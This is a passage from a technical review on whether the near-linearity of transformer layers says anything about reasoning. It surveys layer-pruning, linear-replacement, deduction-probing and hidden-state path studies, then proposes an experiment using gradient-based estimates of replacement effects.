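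Many of the damaged models got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. In s1.1-7B, removing one layer raised the share of looping answers from 30% to between 77% and 97%, depending on the method. Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops but did not restore the benefit of longer thinking.

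Fine-tuning also restored some visible signs of careful reasoning without restoring accuracy. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini count how often s1.1-7B checked its work, backtracked or set subgoals on 30 competition problems. The six fine-tuned versions averaged 2.18 for checking, against 2.17 in the intact model, and 2.28 for backtracking, against 2.07. Only subgoals remained clearly less frequent, at 3.59 against 4.97.

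In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model. Removing certain layers sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K and a programming test but left summarisation mostly stable. These layers differed between models and tasks.

They then gave the models 200 short arithmetic questions, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and looked only at the first token of the answer. In Llama, removing layers near the middle made the correct token much less likely. The model could not write a long solution or fall into a loop before that token, so the removal must have damaged its ability to do arithmetic. In Qwen, removing layer 23 caused many errors in matching parentheses. Removing layer 24 of Mistral made it ramble after a valid answer but did not lower its accuracy. Loops and rambling are therefore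 a poor explanation for the loss of reasoning in these models.

Fine-tuning restored only part of the lost accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers and trained the remaining ones on the intact model's solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama's accuracy on the test problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%.

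Gurnee and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks. Removing Jacobian-lens directions lowered performance on two-step questions far more than on MMLU. MMLU is therefore a poor test of whether a modified model can still reason.

None of the three layer-removal studies chose layers by their linearity scores. They chose layers by the similarity between input and output states, removed layers from the end, merged neighbouring layers or tried every layer in turn. Deleting a layer also removes the linear part of its update, which may be just as necessary as the rest. The results therefore cannot show that reasoning depends on the non-linear part.

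The layer-removal experiments bear indirectly on high linearity scores, because layers that barely change the hidden states have high copying scores and therefore look nearly linear. The researchers selected layers by similarity in direction, which differs slightly from the copying score because it ignores changes in length and does not centre the data. Still, many of the selected layers probably had high linearity scores, and removing them harmed reasoning.

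### Linear replacements on reasoning tests

Replacing layers with matrices is a better test than deleting them, because it keeps the linear part. Erdogan and colleagues replaced attention components chosen by a measure of linear predictability. One of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was trained to write long chains of reasoning. Replacing 12 of its 32 attention components barely changed its accuracy on MMLU, from 55.7% to 55.3%. Replacing 16 lowered it to 35.8%, only slightly above the 32.4% after deletion.

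Erdogan and colleagues describe their eight tests as reasoning benchmarks, but all are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so the model does not have to write a solution in which one step depends on the last. They did have the modified DeepSeek model generate longer text, but they did this to measure its speed.

The main tests of *ReplaceMe* have the same limitation. In Llama 2 7B, replacing a quarter of the layers with one matrix lowered accuracy on MMLU only from 46.8% to 46.4%, but on HellaSwag from 71.3% to 59.4%. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 70% to 63%, while perplexity on LAMBADA rose from 3.1 to 15.9. Deleting the layers without a replacement gave a perplexity of 2,217, so the matrix preserved a great deal, but it is unclear whether it preserved enough for a long calculation. An error that slightly changes the odds among four given answers may matter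 much more when the model has to build on its own intermediate results.

### Deduction after rotations are aligned away

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) studied deduction in small models they trained themselves. Each problem contains some facts, a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C", and a statement to prove. The model has to say whether the statement follows, either by answering directly or by writing out the steps first.

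A rule with two conditions requires the logical "and", which is non-linear but much easier to approximate with an affine map than the exclusive-or. For two independent, balanced bits, the best affine approximation of "and" is half the sum of the bits, minus a quarter. It predicts −¼, ¼, ¼ and ¾ where the correct values are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Its R² is 2/3, compared with 0 for the best affine approximation of the exclusive-or. Both functions are single logical steps with two inputs, so the size of the non-linear error is a poor measure of how much reasoning a layer does.

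Vompa and Tammet wanted to follow the same information through many layers. A direction that reveals a property at one layer often doesn't reveal it at the next, because the model rotates the hidden states. To undo this, they applied the rotation that best aligned each layer's states with the input or output space. Before the alignment, the similarity between the states and fixed directions for roles such as "rule" and "fact" declined with depth, and the alignment restored much of it.

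The paper's motivation for using rotations is partly mistaken. It cites the 0.99 result as near-perfect Procrustes similarity, although that score is not limited to rotations. The recovered similarities are better support for the method.

After the alignment, a linear readout could identify which intermediate statements were provable. It was more accurate in models with more layers, which Vompa and Tammet interpret as traces of a procedure that repeatedly applies the rules to the known facts. The alignment cannot have done any of the logic, because a rotation followed by a linear readout is just another linear readout. The model must already have stored the results in a linearly readable form. But highly non-linear steps can produce this form. For example, a linear readout recovers the exclusive-or perfectly once a layer has computed it.

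The non-linear steps also need not happen in the FFNs. In models with eight layers, including FFNs changed the accuracy of direct answers by −2.4 ± 5.7 percentage points on problems of up to six steps. Attention and normalisation were apparently sufficient, so one could learn little about deduction in such models from linear fits to FFNs alone. FFNs were more useful in a model that applied one layer eight times.

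When Vompa and Tammet increased the depth of their models from 8 to 128 layers, direct answers caught up with written reasoning on problems no deeper than those in training, but written reasoning remained better on deeper problems. They caution that they used toy models on synthetic problems and did not trace causes inside the models. The readout shows where a result is available, but the model may use a different copy of it.

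### Path statistics that depend on length

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured paths through the space of hidden states. Their paths run from one generated token to the next at a fixed layer, rather than through the layers. Directness is the distance between the start and end of a path divided by the length of the path:

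$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0\rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - h_{t-1}\rVert}$$

A straight path scores 1. Longer paths tend to score lower even if nothing else changes. If all steps have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the score is $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000. Models write longer solutions to harder problems, so length alone will tend to lower the scores for harder problems.

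Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning-trained models with similar models without this training. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, in which the task is to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the results of 32 models. To correct for length, they predicted directness from the logarithm of the solution's length, then correlated the part of directness that length did not predict with difficulty.

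On programming problems, the correction changed the median correlation for the reasoning-trained models from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems had seemed to have more wandering paths, but after the correction they had more direct ones. The table shows the corrected medians for both groups.

| Problems | Reasoning-trained models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
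| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The two groups differ clearly only on the programming problems. That difference persisted under other corrections for length, though its size varied, and it appeared among both correct and incorrect solutions. It is still only a correlation. When Gjølbye and colleagues pushed hidden states along a direction that predicted difficulty, the paths did not change in proportion to the push.

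Comparisons of linearity scores could mislead in the same way as comparisons of directness, although the two measures are different. A difficult problem usually produces a longer solution with different words, and its tokens have more text before them. Any of these differences could change the average non-linearity score even if the model reasons the same way.

### An experiment to connect the scores to reasoning

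A suitable experiment could start with pairs of problems like those Vompa and Tammet used in training. They changed a few facts or rules to make a provable statement unprovable, or the reverse, while keeping the surface features similar. In the original problems, how often the statement occurred correlated at 0.43 with whether it was provable. Adding the modified problems reduced this correlation to 0.08. A third version of each problem could state the answer outright, so that no inference would be needed.

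Researchers would fit a matrix to each layer on a large amount of other text, including enough logic problems to cover their vocabulary. They would then compute the matrix's error at each token, along with the lengths of the token's hidden state and update. At a single token, they would replace the layer's output $h_i$ with the matrix's prediction $\hat h_i$, let the model continue, and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer. As a control, they would instead add to $h_i$ an error of the same length from another token at that layer.

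Testing every token at every layer this way would be expensive. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) uses a shortcut for a related problem, which is to find the tokens in a chain of reasoning that matter most. One of its measures is the effect of setting a token's hidden state to zero at one layer. Instead of running the model again for each token, the method estimates the effects from derivatives, and it needs only two backward passes through the model for the whole chain. The same idea would work for linear replacements:

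$$\text{change in } \log p(\text{answer}) \approx g_i^\top(\hat h_i - h_i)$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of the log probability with respect to the token's state. An error of length 82 has an estimated effect of zero if it is at right angles to $g_i$. An error of length 1 that points directly against a $g_i$ of length 3 lowers the log probability by 3, which divides the probability by about 20. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, so researchers would still have to check a sample of tokens by actual replacement.

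The last stage would use problems that need one, two, four or more steps. The model would write out its solutions with the replacements in place, and researchers would grade the final answers. If the bright spots mark key points of reasoning, replacing the layer's output there should reduce accuracy more than control errors of the same length do, and the gap should be larger when the problem requires inference than when the answer is in the text. If the loss of accuracy depends only on the length of the error, the colours show only error size. If small errors at dark spots often change the answer, as in the exclusive-or example, the heatmap misses steps that the model needs.
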